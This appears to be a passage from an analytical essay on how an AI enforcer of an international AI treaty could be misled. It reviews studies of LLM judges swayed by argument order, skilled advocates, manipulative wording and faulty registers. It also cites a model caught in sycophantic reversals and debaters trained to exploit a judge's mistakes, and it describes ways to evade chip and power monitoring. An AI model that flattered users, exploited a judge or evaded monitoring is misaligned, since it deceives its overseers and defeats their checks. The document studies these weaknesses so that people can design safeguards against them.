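
Two of the judges could often identify the conflict when asked about it. Xu gave each judge the same evidence again in a fresh conversation and asked only whether it contained material evidence both for and against the claim, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On claims with one-sided evidence that they had judged correctly, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two judges failed a check on whether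 this question worked for them, so Xu draws no conclusion about them. Because the question directs attention to the conflict, the result doesn't prove that the judges had noticed it when they chose their verdicts.

In a further test, the judges had to list the evidence on each side before deciding. That reduced one-sided verdicts from 44 to 27 for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 45 to 33 for Claude Sonnet 5. In about two-thirds of the remaining one-sided verdicts, the judge had listed evidence for the other side. Requiring an enforcer to set out both sides would therefore help somewhat, and would let auditors spot verdicts that don't follow from the enforcer's own list.

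Two other obvious remedies did less well. Xu tried them on a panel of three older models that decided by majority. The panel gave one-sided verdicts on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims. The first remedy was to act only on confident verdicts. But the panel's average confidence was 90% when it wrongly took a side and 93% when it did so correctly, so a cut-off strict enough to remove most errors would also remove many correct verdicts. An enforcer's action threshold likewise works only if the stated probability falls when the evidence is mixed.

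The second remedy was to treat a claim as conflicting if any one of the three judges did. In nearly half of the panel's one-sided verdicts, two judges had outvoted a third that did not take a side. The stricter rule reduced one-sided verdicts from 19% to 10% of conflicting claims, but accuracy on claims with a clear answer fell from 78% to 67%. An enforcer that used this rule would wrongly accuse fewer operators on mixed evidence but leave more clear breaches unpunished.

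These rates depend on the annotators' labels, which nobody has independently confirmed. Xu began reviewing them but did not finish. For example, one claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a dangerous lack of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The annotators labeled this case conflicting, while the panel of older models labeled it refuted, which many careful people would accept. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be reasonable judgments about which evidence matters more. The experiment also doesn't show that an interest group could choose which side a judge would take.

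### The skill of the advocate and the order of the arguments

A group could influence which side an AI judge chooses by arguing its case better. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters in legal disputes. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed, so competent people could reasonably support either side. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. Twenty set-ups of various models acted as judges. In each trial, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, written by different advocates, and named the winner.

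Each advocate argued a randomly chosen side, so a judge unaffected by the arguments would have favoured each advocate half the time. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time on average, and the strongest beat the weakest in 63% to 91% of trials. An enforcer influenced in this way would favour the groups that can afford the best advocate.

Some of this influence is legitimate, because a judge ought to respond to good arguments. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate content from style by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments the parties had made in the real case. In all eight match-ups, an advocate with the summary won more often than the same advocate without it, though usually only slightly, so content made some difference. Because these cases have no agreed right answer, the experiment can't show how often a skilful advocate led a judge to the wrong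 one.

The order of the arguments should not affect the verdict. Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between the strongest and the weakest advocate with the order of the parties reversed, and between 11% and 58% of the results changed, depending on the judge. Some judges tended to favour the first side to argue, some the second, and others changed their verdicts without consistently favouring either position. An enforcer could hear every case in both orders and act only if the verdicts matched, but with the least stable of these judges that would leave more than half the cases undecided.

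That judge, a small model with minimal reasoning, also appeared to be among the hardest to persuade. The stronger advocate won only about 58% of the time, apparently because the judge could hardly tell the arguments apart. It would have ranked among the best judges on a test that measured only how often the stronger advocate won.

In a further experiment, Suttle and Lillis first had each judge decide without any arguments, then gave it only an argument for the opposite result. This resembles an accusation that nobody answers. The six set-ups that used large proprietary models changed 7% to 19% of their decisions, while the other fourteen changed 29% to 93%.

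Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed its decision more often when the prompt included that decision, followed by a reply that argued against it. It did so 55% or 66% of the time, depending on how much reasoning it could do, compared with 11% or 18% when it was shown the same arguments without its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. GPT-5.1, however, was less likely to change its decision when it was shown the earlier one. An enforcer that heard appeals might need to send each one to a copy that had not been shown the first ruling, but its designers would have to test whether this helped their system.

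Manipulative wording can also influence AI judges. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models and found that all were susceptible, often scoring wrong solutions to math problems too highly.

### Gaps in the record and missing sources

Besides arguments, an enforcer would rely on registers, such as lists of licensed facilities or declared chips. These registers usually have gaps, and an operator can create a gap by failing to report a sale. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice when a register is incomplete and the documents they are given suggest otherwise.

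The task was to check whether an answer cited a technical standard that was still in force on a given date. Shah, Kakade and Patel used 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both the old and the new standard, without any sentence that stated the replacement. They could also see a line from a register of replacements. The researchers deleted half the replacements from that register, so that it wrongly listed 24 of the old standards as in force. Their main measure was how many of those 24 errors each judge caught:

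| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the faulty register as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Every judge did worse with more information. In most of the cases a judge missed, it raised no objection, so a person reading its report would have had no warning.

Trusting a register can be reasonable, since the judges caught nearly every error when the register was correct. How much a missing entry should count depends on how complete the register is. Suppose the texts alone make a judge 95% sure that a standard has been replaced (odds of 19 to 1). If the register omits half of all replacements, a missing entry should halve those odds, which lowers the probability only to about 90%. If the register omits just 1% of replacements, a missing entry should divide the odds by 100, which lowers the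 probability to 16%. The judges behaved roughly as if they assumed the register was nearly complete, though they had not been told that it was.

The judges still missed the errors when the line used the more cautious, and true, wording "no replacement recorded". With a warning that the register was incomplete, or a label marking the line as an unverified note, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude caught most of the errors the line had made them miss, but Gemma caught at most 5 of 13. Claude's improvement was too small to be statistically reliable. Where judges caught these errors again, they also went back to raising false alarms about standards that were still in force. A warning therefore makes a judge rely more on its own reading of the texts, which can be wrong.

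Shah and colleagues studied one kind of error in one collection of documents and don't claim that all LLM judges defer to records. But their experiment suggests that an interest group could mislead an enforcer that inherits files from national agencies by removing an entry from a file, without having to forge one. The enforcer might then disregard other evidence that it would otherwise have understood.

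Sometimes a judge has nothing to compare a claim with. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied what judges saw when checking other language models' text for errors. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that its sources didn't say. A judge that saw only this careful reply found no errors in three attempts. Once it also saw the sources, it pointed out that one gave a price range.

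On a benchmark of claims drawn from documents, three AI judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source document, where chance is 50%, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Having the source made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. This supports the earlier point that an enforcer's intelligence can't make up for a log it never receives.

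In a related test, the judges kept 98% of their ability to find errors when they saw only the most relevant 11% of the source. That would save an enforcer a lot of reading, provided it chose the 11% itself. Extra material could even do harm. When Kumar and colleagues put a correct summary of a news article next to the article, most of the precision that the article had added disappeared. An operator might similarly make an enforcer less precise by attaching its own accurate summary to a raw log, though nobody has tested this.

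Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company, wrote down their predictions before running the experiments. Of 81 specific predictions they tested, 32 met the standard they had set and 50 at least went in the expected direction. The theory behind the predictions therefore did poorly, but the benefit of seeing the source was large and appeared with all three judges.

### Testing an enforcer before it has power

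All the judges in these experiments were general-purpose models working on benchmarks. Nobody had trained them to weigh evidence from states with a stake in the result, and later models may behave differently. Their error rates are therefore a poor forecast of an enforcer's. An enforcer might err less often, because its designers would try to correct known weaknesses, or more often, because an interest group would look for the omission or argument that misled it most. The experiments did not test that kind of search, since Shah and colleagues removed entries at random and Xu used evidence that annotators had collected in good faith.

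Greater ability doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The large proprietary models were the hardest to sway with a single argument. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which judged as well as any model from the texts alone, had the largest drop in performance when it saw the faulty register.

The fact that researchers could run these experiments at all is a reason for optimism. Suttle and Lillis ran 24,000 trials in their main experiment, then repeated some of them with only the order changed. No human tribunal could hear so many cases, or forget a case before hearing it again. Before giving an enforcer the power to punish anyone, its designers could prepare thousands of files in which they knew the truth, slant each one in a known way, and measure how often the enforcer went wrong.

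A good test of this kind would look at the enforcer's stated probabilities as well as its verdicts. Recall the rival that held three thermal images and handed over only the one that showed steady heat. An enforcer that assumed there were no others put the probability of a breach at 63%. Suppose the test files came from accusers that always held three images and showed a steady one whenever they had it. At least one of the three would show steady heat in 99.2% of breaches and 48.8% of innocent cases, so the correct probability would be

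0.992 × 0.3 / (0.992 × 0.3 + 0.488 × 0.7), or about 47%.

Across a thousand such files, the designers would see that the enforcer estimated a 63% chance of breach when only about 47% of the facilities were in breach. They could then correct the estimate, which would bring it below the 50% threshold.

The more slanted files the enforcer judges without an error, the lower the error rate its designers can rule out. An enforcer that erred on 1% of slanted files would have only about a 5% chance of judging 300 of them without an error. To rule out an error rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the designers would need about 3,000 files. But this holds only for slants like the ones in the test. If one slanted file in a million misleads the enforcer, a random sample of 3,000 will almost certainly not include such a file, while an interest group with a copy of the enforcer can keep searching until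 it finds one.

Testers would therefore have to search as well, for example by training senders against the enforcer as Cheng and You did. They go first and can change the enforcer when they find a weakness, but interest groups could keep searching for as long as it stayed in use. Each change could introduce new faults, so the designers would have to repeat the tests on the exact system they meant to use. Even the choice of computing provider can matter. When Xu tested gpt-oss-120b on conflicting claims, it gave 72 one-sided verdicts through one provider and 57 through another, although a few replies in the second run were unusable.

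Auditors could also use this method on live cases by deleting one informant's reports from the file, running the case again and seeing whether the verdict changed. Nobody could do this with the American analysts who assessed Iraq's biological weapons in 2002, because nobody could make them forget Curveball's claims. If deleting the reports changed the AI's verdict, the enforcer could delay punishment until it had confirmed the informant's claims another way. The auditor would also have to delete every other report that repeated those claims, including reports that didn't name their source.

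## Opposing parties: when rival evidence corrects the record

An enforcer will often hear from more than one interested party. If a rival accuses the owner of a computing facility, the owner will want to respond, and each may have evidence that the other left out. Adversarial courts and the protection of free speech rest partly on the belief that such contests bring out the truth. Economic models support that belief only under particular assumptions, and an interest group could try to make any of those assumptions false.

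### The accuser and the owner

In the earlier example, a rival handed over only the most damaging of its three thermal images, and the enforcer put the probability of a breach at 63%. If the owner has bought the same three images and hands over the other two, the probability falls to just under 10%. The enforcer doesn't need to ask how many images the rival held, because the owner has a strong reason to supply the missing ones.

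Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when competition like this brings out all the relevant evidence, assuming that senders can withhold evidence but not forge it. A sophisticated receiver that knows what evidence might exist and what the parties want may not need competition, because it can infer from a single sender's silence that the missing evidence is unfavorable to that sender. Competition is not generally enough for a receiver that lacks this sophistication or knowledge. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication or knowledge.

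Suppose a naive enforcer treats the evidence it has received as the complete record. The owner of a facility gains by supplying missing evidence if the enforcer is about to close the facility but would clear it on the complete record, and the accuser gains by doing so in the opposite case. So a wrong decision can't last if the party it hurts has the missing evidence and can afford to show it. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) states the more general condition that, whatever the truth is, at least one sender must want it known.

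Current AI judges often fail to detect that a register is incomplete. Opposing parties could help an AI enforcer with this weakness, because an opponent with something to lose would point out the missing entry. They would not help with AI judges' tendency to pick one side when the evidence conflicts, and competition between parties would produce more conflicting evidence.

### Which way the advisers lean

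Opposition can also help when nobody can verify the claims. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second adviser to Crawford and Sobel's model of a biased sender. Both advisers know the truth, and one speaks after hearing the other. The receiver never gains from consulting both if they are biased in the same direction, but always gains if they are biased in opposite directions.

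In the earlier example, the rival wanted the restriction to be 0.05 higher than the facility's true danger, on a scale from 0 to 1, and could credibly name only one of three broad bands. Another accuser that wants the restriction 0.10 too high adds nothing, because it has no reason to correct a modest exaggeration. (The informant whom an Iraqi exile group brought forward in support of the mobile laboratory story leaned the same way as Curveball's account.)

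Now suppose the other adviser is the owner, who wants the restriction 0.05 lower than the true danger. The enforcer adopts the owner's figure if it is more than 0.10 below the accuser's, and otherwise adopts the accuser's.

- If the danger is 0.60 and the accuser reports 0.60, the owner would ideally like 0.55. A restriction just under 0.50 is slightly further from that than 0.60 is, so the owner doesn't object.
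- If the danger is 0.55 and the accuser reports 0.60, the owner would ideally like 0.50. It proposes a figure just under 0.50 and gets almost exactly what it wants. The accuser wanted 0.60, so it would have done better to report 0.55 truthfully.

The accuser now has a reason to report the exact danger, except near the bottom of the scale. If the accuser reports a danger of 0.03 as 0.08, the owner can't object because doing so would require proposing a figure below zero. Krishna and Morgan show that some information is always lost when each adviser speaks once, but that allowing a rebuttal can sometimes recover it.

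The result relies on both advisers knowing the danger exactly and on the enforcer knowing each adviser's bias. If an honest accuser mistook a danger of 0.55 for 0.60, the owner would make the same objection and the restriction would end up 0.05 too low.

### Paying people to look for evidence

In these models the parties already have the information, but in practice somebody has to find it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue that two advocates with opposed interests can be better at finding it than one neutral investigator. In their model, nobody can observe how hard an agent searches, and the agent's pay can depend only on the final decision.

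Suppose a facility operates under light restrictions. Evidence of danger would close it, and evidence of safety would lift the restrictions. An investigator earns a bonus if either happens. Once he has found evidence of danger, he has nothing to gain from looking for evidence of safety, because the two would cancel out and leave the restrictions as they were. A larger bonus would not make him keep looking, and a bonus for leaving the restrictions in place would reward him for doing nothing. An advocate who argues that the facility is safe has a reason to search whether or not the opposing advocate has found evidence of danger.

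This argument applies less to the enforcer, because an AI investigator that wanted only the right verdict would need no bonus. It still applies to the states and firms that supply evidence. It might also apply during training, if developers rewarded the investigator for findings that changed the verdict.

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser who shares the decision-maker's interests but starts with a different opinion. The more they disagree, the more reason the adviser has to gather evidence, but the less of it the adviser reveals. An enforcer that relies on committed advocates would therefore need one on each side.

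*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who investigates with one who only listens to the parties. The adversarial procedure does better in this model, even when the investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. Shin attributes the advantage to the burden of proof, which the arbitrator can place on the party more likely to have evidence.

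In a simplified example, the prior is 30% and the action threshold is 50%, as before. An accuser can sometimes prove a real breach, and an owner can sometimes prove real compliance. An investigator who finds out the truth half the time would leave the facility open the other half, and so make mistakes in 15% of all cases.

| Chance the accuser can prove a breach | Chance the owner can prove compliance | Probability of a breach if neither proves anything | Enforcer's decision in that case | Mistakes |
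|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 5% | leave open | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | leave open | 15% |
| 10% | 90% | 79% | close | 7% |

The parties' average chance of having proof is 50% in every row, the same as the investigator's. But when one party is much better informed than the other, the enforcer can infer a lot from that party's silence.

The enforcer has to know which party that is. Suppose it believes the owner could prove compliance 90% of the time, as in the last row, when the real figure is 10%. It would close every facility whose owner had no proof, and would close an innocent facility in 63% of all cases. An interest group could therefore gain by persuading the enforcer that its opponents keep excellent records.

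Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare an estimate based on each party's most favourable evidence with the average that a neutral investigator would calculate, and find that neither is always better. Suppose the accuser shows the hottest of ten thermal readings, the owner shows the coolest, and the enforcer takes the midpoint. The midpoint's variance is less than half that of the average of all ten if the errors are spread evenly between two limits, but nearly twice that of the average if the errors follow a bell curve.

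*Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models a dispute in which the parties can distort evidence at a cost. The two parties never both testify. When the evidence strongly favours one party, that party testifies, and when it is close to what the arbiter already expected, neither does. If neither party testified, an enforcer would have to rely on its prior, which older selected evidence may have distorted.

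### When both sides can order tests

In the Bayesian persuasion example, the enforcer closed every facility that the rival's test flagged, although each flagged facility had only a 50% probability of being in breach. The rival's test worked because nobody else ordered one. The owner could order a second test that identified a few of the violators among the flagged facilities, which would lower the probability for the rest to just under 50%. Nearly all the flagged facilities would then stay open.

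The rival would in turn want those examined more closely. Some party gains from a further test as long as any facility's probability of breach is between 0% and 100%. So when both sides can order any test, the only stable outcome is that the enforcer learns the truth about every facility, and its mistakes fall from 30% of cases to none.

Gentzkow and Kamenica use a more general model to show when competition never reveals less than collusion, whatever the senders want. Each sender must be able to bring about any more informative result that the senders could produce together, whatever the others do. Without this condition, collusion reveals more for some sets of interests.

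In their example of a failure, two drug companies can each test only their own drug. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if that drug's chance of working well is above 50%. If neither company tests, each sells to 25% of patients, and if both test, each sells to 34%. But if only one tests, it sells to 20% and its competitor to 40%. Each company therefore does better by not testing, whatever the other does, and patients learn nothing. If the companies could test each other's drugs, each would have a reason to do so, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

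States that are allowed to test only their own facilities could end up in the same position. A treaty that let them order tests of each other's facilities would come closer to meeting the condition that makes competition reliable.

Speed can cause a similar problem. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, two news firms choose between a fast report and a thorough one. Thorough reports are more informative, but weaker reporters take longer to produce them, so the delay exposes the weaker firm. If the firms care mainly about winning customers, both choose the fast report. An embargo on early reports helps. An enforcer could likewise hold routine accusations until a fixed date, but not urgent warnings.

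The model assumes that tests are free, that everyone sees the results, and that the parties have no private information when they choose a test. It also assumes that no party can obscure useful evidence with useless material, and that all parties choose their tests at the same time. When parties act in turn, each may withhold evidence for fear of what others would reveal in reply. For example, an owner might hold back a reassuring test if publishing it would provoke the rival to release something worse.

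### Where opposition breaks down

Opposing parties may want to hide the same fact. Suppose a rival and an owner both use a cooling system that makes their facilities look less active in thermal images. The rival could discredit the owner's images by explaining the system, but this would also discredit its own. If disclosure would cost the rival $30 million and the closure of the owner's facility would gain it only $10 million, the rival will keep quiet.

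The enforcer could offer a reward for disclosure. The reward would have to exceed $20 million to persuade the rival, but a supplier or an engineer with less to lose might accept much less. Rewards also encourage people to invent secrets, so the enforcer could safely pay only for information it can check. The offer would fail if everyone who knows the secret would face punishment at home too severe for the reward to make up for.

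A party with more money can gather more evidence and skew the result. If the accuser shows the hottest of 20 readings and the owner shows the coolest of two, the midpoint will be too high. With bell-shaped errors, the excess averages about two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of the typical error in one reading). Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that an adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost. But because individual wealth limits what each side can spend on investigation, an inquisitorial procedure, in which the state controls all the spending, may be better.

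A public advocate, paid by the enforcer to argue for the weaker side, could take the missing 18 readings. But it would need to know how many the stronger side took, and the stronger side could respond by taking more. The money would presumably come from the treaty's members, so a powerful state that disliked losing cases could press for a smaller budget.

Funding doesn't help an accuser that has no access to the owner's site. A right of access would let the accuser's experts examine the owner's logs under supervision, but that could expose the secrets that make states reluctant to accept monitoring. Using an AI as the accuser's advocate might reduce this risk. The AI could read the logs on a sealed machine, send out only its argument and then be erased. The owner would still have to trust that the argument didn't contain the secrets, and the accuser would have to trust that the logs were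 complete.

Sometimes the people who would suffer most from a wrong decision have no part in the case. Two large states might contest a facility's closure on grounds of military advantage, while a neighbouring country would bear most of the harm from an accident there. Neither large state has much reason to look for evidence of that danger. A public advocate could represent the neighbour, but someone would first have to notice that it had an interest, and the advocate could argue only from the evidence it obtained. If the enforcer used a copy of itself as the advocate, the copy might overlook the same things the enforcer does.

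The owner may also pay the rival to stay silent. Suppose a true accusation is worth $10 million to the rival, and closure would cost the owner $50 million. Any payment between those amounts leaves both better off. To break up the deal with a reward, the enforcer would have to offer more than $40 million, which could encourage false accusations if it couldn't verify the charge. Two states that each have evidence against the other could make a similar deal without money, by both staying silent.

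Buying silence would cost the owner more if there were more potential accusers. If six states held the evidence and each wanted at least $10 million to stay silent, the owner would have to pay at least $60 million to avoid a $50 million loss. This protection depends on having several independent sources of evidence, and few states have the satellites or intelligence services to be one.

### Debates judged by people and by AI

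Some AI safety researchers have proposed that people or weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones by judging debates. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and the judge decides which is right. Experiments often compare debate with a single AI advocate that defends an assigned answer, true or false.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, whereas accuracy with a single advocate went from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the single advocate argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, only 49.3% of those judges ended with the right answer. An enforcer that heard only an accuser might face a similar risk.

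Debate's benefit over a single advocate was clearest for people with mainstream views, who finished at 71.1% after a debate and about 56% after hearing one advocate. Sceptics finished at 69.0% after a debate and 64.3% after one advocate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human and AI judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each question paired a true statement with a false one, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended them in three short turns each. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. A single advocate did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

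After a debate, the human judges were still wrong in about four cases out of ten, compared with five out of ten for guessing. Their more confident judgments were more often right. In a larger group that included people who later discussed the case with others, accuracy after the debate was 61.3% overall and 74.0% for judgments with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

The AI judges gave mixed results. These are some of the scores for models that answered from their own knowledge, then again after reading a debate:

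| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | no |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

Claude Sonnet 4 also did significantly worse after hearing a single advocate, falling from 84.38% to 76.56%. An enforcer's designers could not assume from these results that adding an opposing advocate would improve its decisions, and would have to test the particular model.

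Debate may also fail to correct a mistaken prior. Carro and colleagues told some AI judges to start from a false general belief about the topic. With that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.13% to 8.08% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.54% to 20.2%. An enforcer that inherited slanted files might find the side that agreed with those files more convincing. But the judges were also told to answer from the assigned point of view, so some may have been following that instruction.

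Several copies of the same judge gave little protection. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to discuss a case and agree, accuracy fell from 48.96% to 44.04%. When they could disagree, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models from 58.26% to 64.29%, but those panels also had varied personas, so the choice of models may not explain the improvement.

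In these experiments, the debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see, and the AI judges had probably learned many of the relevant facts in training, so debate could add little. But an enforcer judging last week's activity at a particular facility could not have learned the facts in advance.

Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments that come closer to this situation. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with a debate than with a single advocate when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker AI judges in this setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when there was no hidden text, AI judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly.

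Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. If the judge knows nothing about the text, each debater can reveal a passage the other would rather leave out. But debate may only expose a judge that already knows the answer to a persuasive argument for the wrong one.

The hidden-text experiments are therefore a more relevant and more encouraging guide to an enforcer. But both debaters in those experiments could read the text. In a real case the owner has the logs and the accuser may have only a satellite image, so the accuser can't point to the line in the logs that the owner left out. Giving the accuser a right to see the logs would bring the case closer to the experiments. Advocates with a stake in the result would also practise their arguments. According to Carro and colleagues,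 Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters against a weaker AI judge and improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

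## Evidence the enforcer gathers itself, and how its inspectors can be overloaded

Opposing parties can correct each other only with evidence that at least one of them has and wants to show. An enforcer with its own sensors and inspectors can find evidence that both would leave out.

Suppose the enforcer has a heat sensor at the facility with a 30% probability of a breach and an action threshold of 50%. Like the satellite images, the sensor gives a steady reading for 80% of banned runs and 20% of lawful work. An uneven reading lowers the probability of a breach to just under 10%. If the rival then hands over its most damaging image, taken on another night, the probability only rises back to 30%, so the facility stays open.

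The sensor also weakens a rival that orders a slanted but openly described test. Without the sensor, the rival's best test can get 60% of facilities closed, half of them by mistake. With it, the enforcer closes the 38% of facilities that give a steady reading, and the rival can get only another 12% closed by testing the rest. Mistakes fall from 30% of cases to 20%.

Measurements can also expose false and incomplete filings. If an operator's power log shows low use on a night when the sensor recorded full load, the log is wrong. If the operator submitted no log for that night, the enforcer can tell from the sensor record which log to request.

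### When an accusation prompts a check

An accusation without evidence can still be useful if it prompts the enforcer to investigate. In Rasmusen's model, only the risk of a check deters false claims, and the value of lobbying depends on what the decision-maker would have done without it.

Suppose a conclusive check costs the enforcer a tenth as much as a wrong decision. If nobody could file accusations, it would check every facility and make no mistakes. Now suppose rivals can file accusations for $1 million each, and a closure is worth $4 million to them. The enforcer checks 75% of the facilities they accuse, which is just enough to make false accusers break even on average. It now checks only a quarter of all facilities, but a few false accusations succeed and it makes mistakes in 0.8% of cases.

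If a check were four-tenths as bad as a wrong decision, the enforcer would not check anyone unprompted. It would miss every breach and so be wrong in 30% of cases. Accusations would reduce that to 5%.

Rasmusen concludes that lobbying harms the public when it replaces an investigation and helps when no investigation would have taken place. It is most useful on minor or technical matters where the decision-maker is confident but wrong. In his model, though, a politician who skips an investigation saves only his own effort. An enforcer with a fixed number of inspectors could send them to other sites instead, so it might reasonably accept a few more mistakes at the facilities they would have inspected.

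### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certified Volkswagen's diesel cars based on laboratory tests, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the work.

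Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that the Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and the Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit on the standard test cycle in a California state laboratory. The BMW generally stayed at or below the limit on the road, so faulty equipment was unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' high readings.

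It took another 16 months to establish the cause:

- In May 2014 the results became public, and the EPA and California's Air Resources Board asked Volkswagen to explain them. The company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions.
- In December 2014 Volkswagen began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update that it said would fix the problem.
- In May 2015 the California board began testing updated cars. Their emissions were still too high on the road.
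- In July the board shared its findings with Volkswagen and the EPA. The regulators made it clear that they would not certify the 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.
- On 3 September Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to defeat the tests. On 18 September the EPA issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars, some of which emitted up to 40 times the limit.

According to the EPA's notice, the software used signals such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect a laboratory test. It ran the full emission controls during the test and reduced them on the road. Cars with and without this software would therefore both pass, so the EPA could learn almost nothing from a pass about whether a car had it (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The road test was informative because the software did not detect that it was a test.

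The measurements alone did not show why the emissions were high, and Volkswagen delayed the regulators for more than a year with its explanations. California's second round of tests discredited those explanations, and Volkswagen admitted the real cause after regulators threatened to withhold certificates. An AI enforcer would similarly need the power to repeat a measurement after the operator had explained the first one, and to withhold permission until the explanation held up.

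### What an enforcer of an AI agreement could measure

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), divides the work of policing an AI agreement into three tasks: watching the chips in known facilities, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. Several methods could serve more than one of these. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six, all of which would leave an enforcer dependent on somebody else:

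| Method | Readiness | Whom the enforcer would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | some exist, but they need much more development | chip designers and manufacturers |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | need development | the host, for access |
| Power meters and similar sensors | need development | the host, for access and a description of its work |
| Whistleblower programmes | nearly ready, effectiveness unclear | insiders willing to talk |
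| Interviews with staff | nearly ready, effectiveness unclear | the host, for access, and staff, for honesty |
| National intelligence | in use, effectiveness unclear | the states that collect it |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until those methods improve substantially. More recent experiments show some improvement. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip, recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering queries with a trained model, and fitted a detector to those recordings. The detector flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

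The operator still supplies part of the evidence, because the detector learns what permitted work looks like from recordings made on the operator's chip. Kimpson found that if the operator corrupted those recordings, the detector could miss hidden training without any sign of failure. A verifier can test the detector by running some known training, but this doesn't reveal every kind of corruption. The experiment used a small model on a single chip, and nobody adapted the hidden training to evade this detector.

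A power meter on a whole data centre would need less cooperation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. One of the eight disguises they tried hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but they caught at least 87% of the runs that used it when they observed for a full day. In small-scale training, this disguise required roughly two to four times as much computing to get the same result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes keeping a timestamped fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a site, so that an operator could later be required to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. The design is still schematic and does not cover undeclared sites.

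*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that MIRI published, has a fallback for all these weaknesses. Operators must switch off any chips whose use the treaty's technical body can't verify, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. An operator that obstructs measurement therefore loses the use of its chips, whereas it would usually benefit from the uncertainty. According to the draft, inspectors would probably need continuous physical access at first. It cites an estimate of two to five years for developing on-chip controls that would resist a capable state that feared getting caught.

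### Tracking chips with the manufacturer's help

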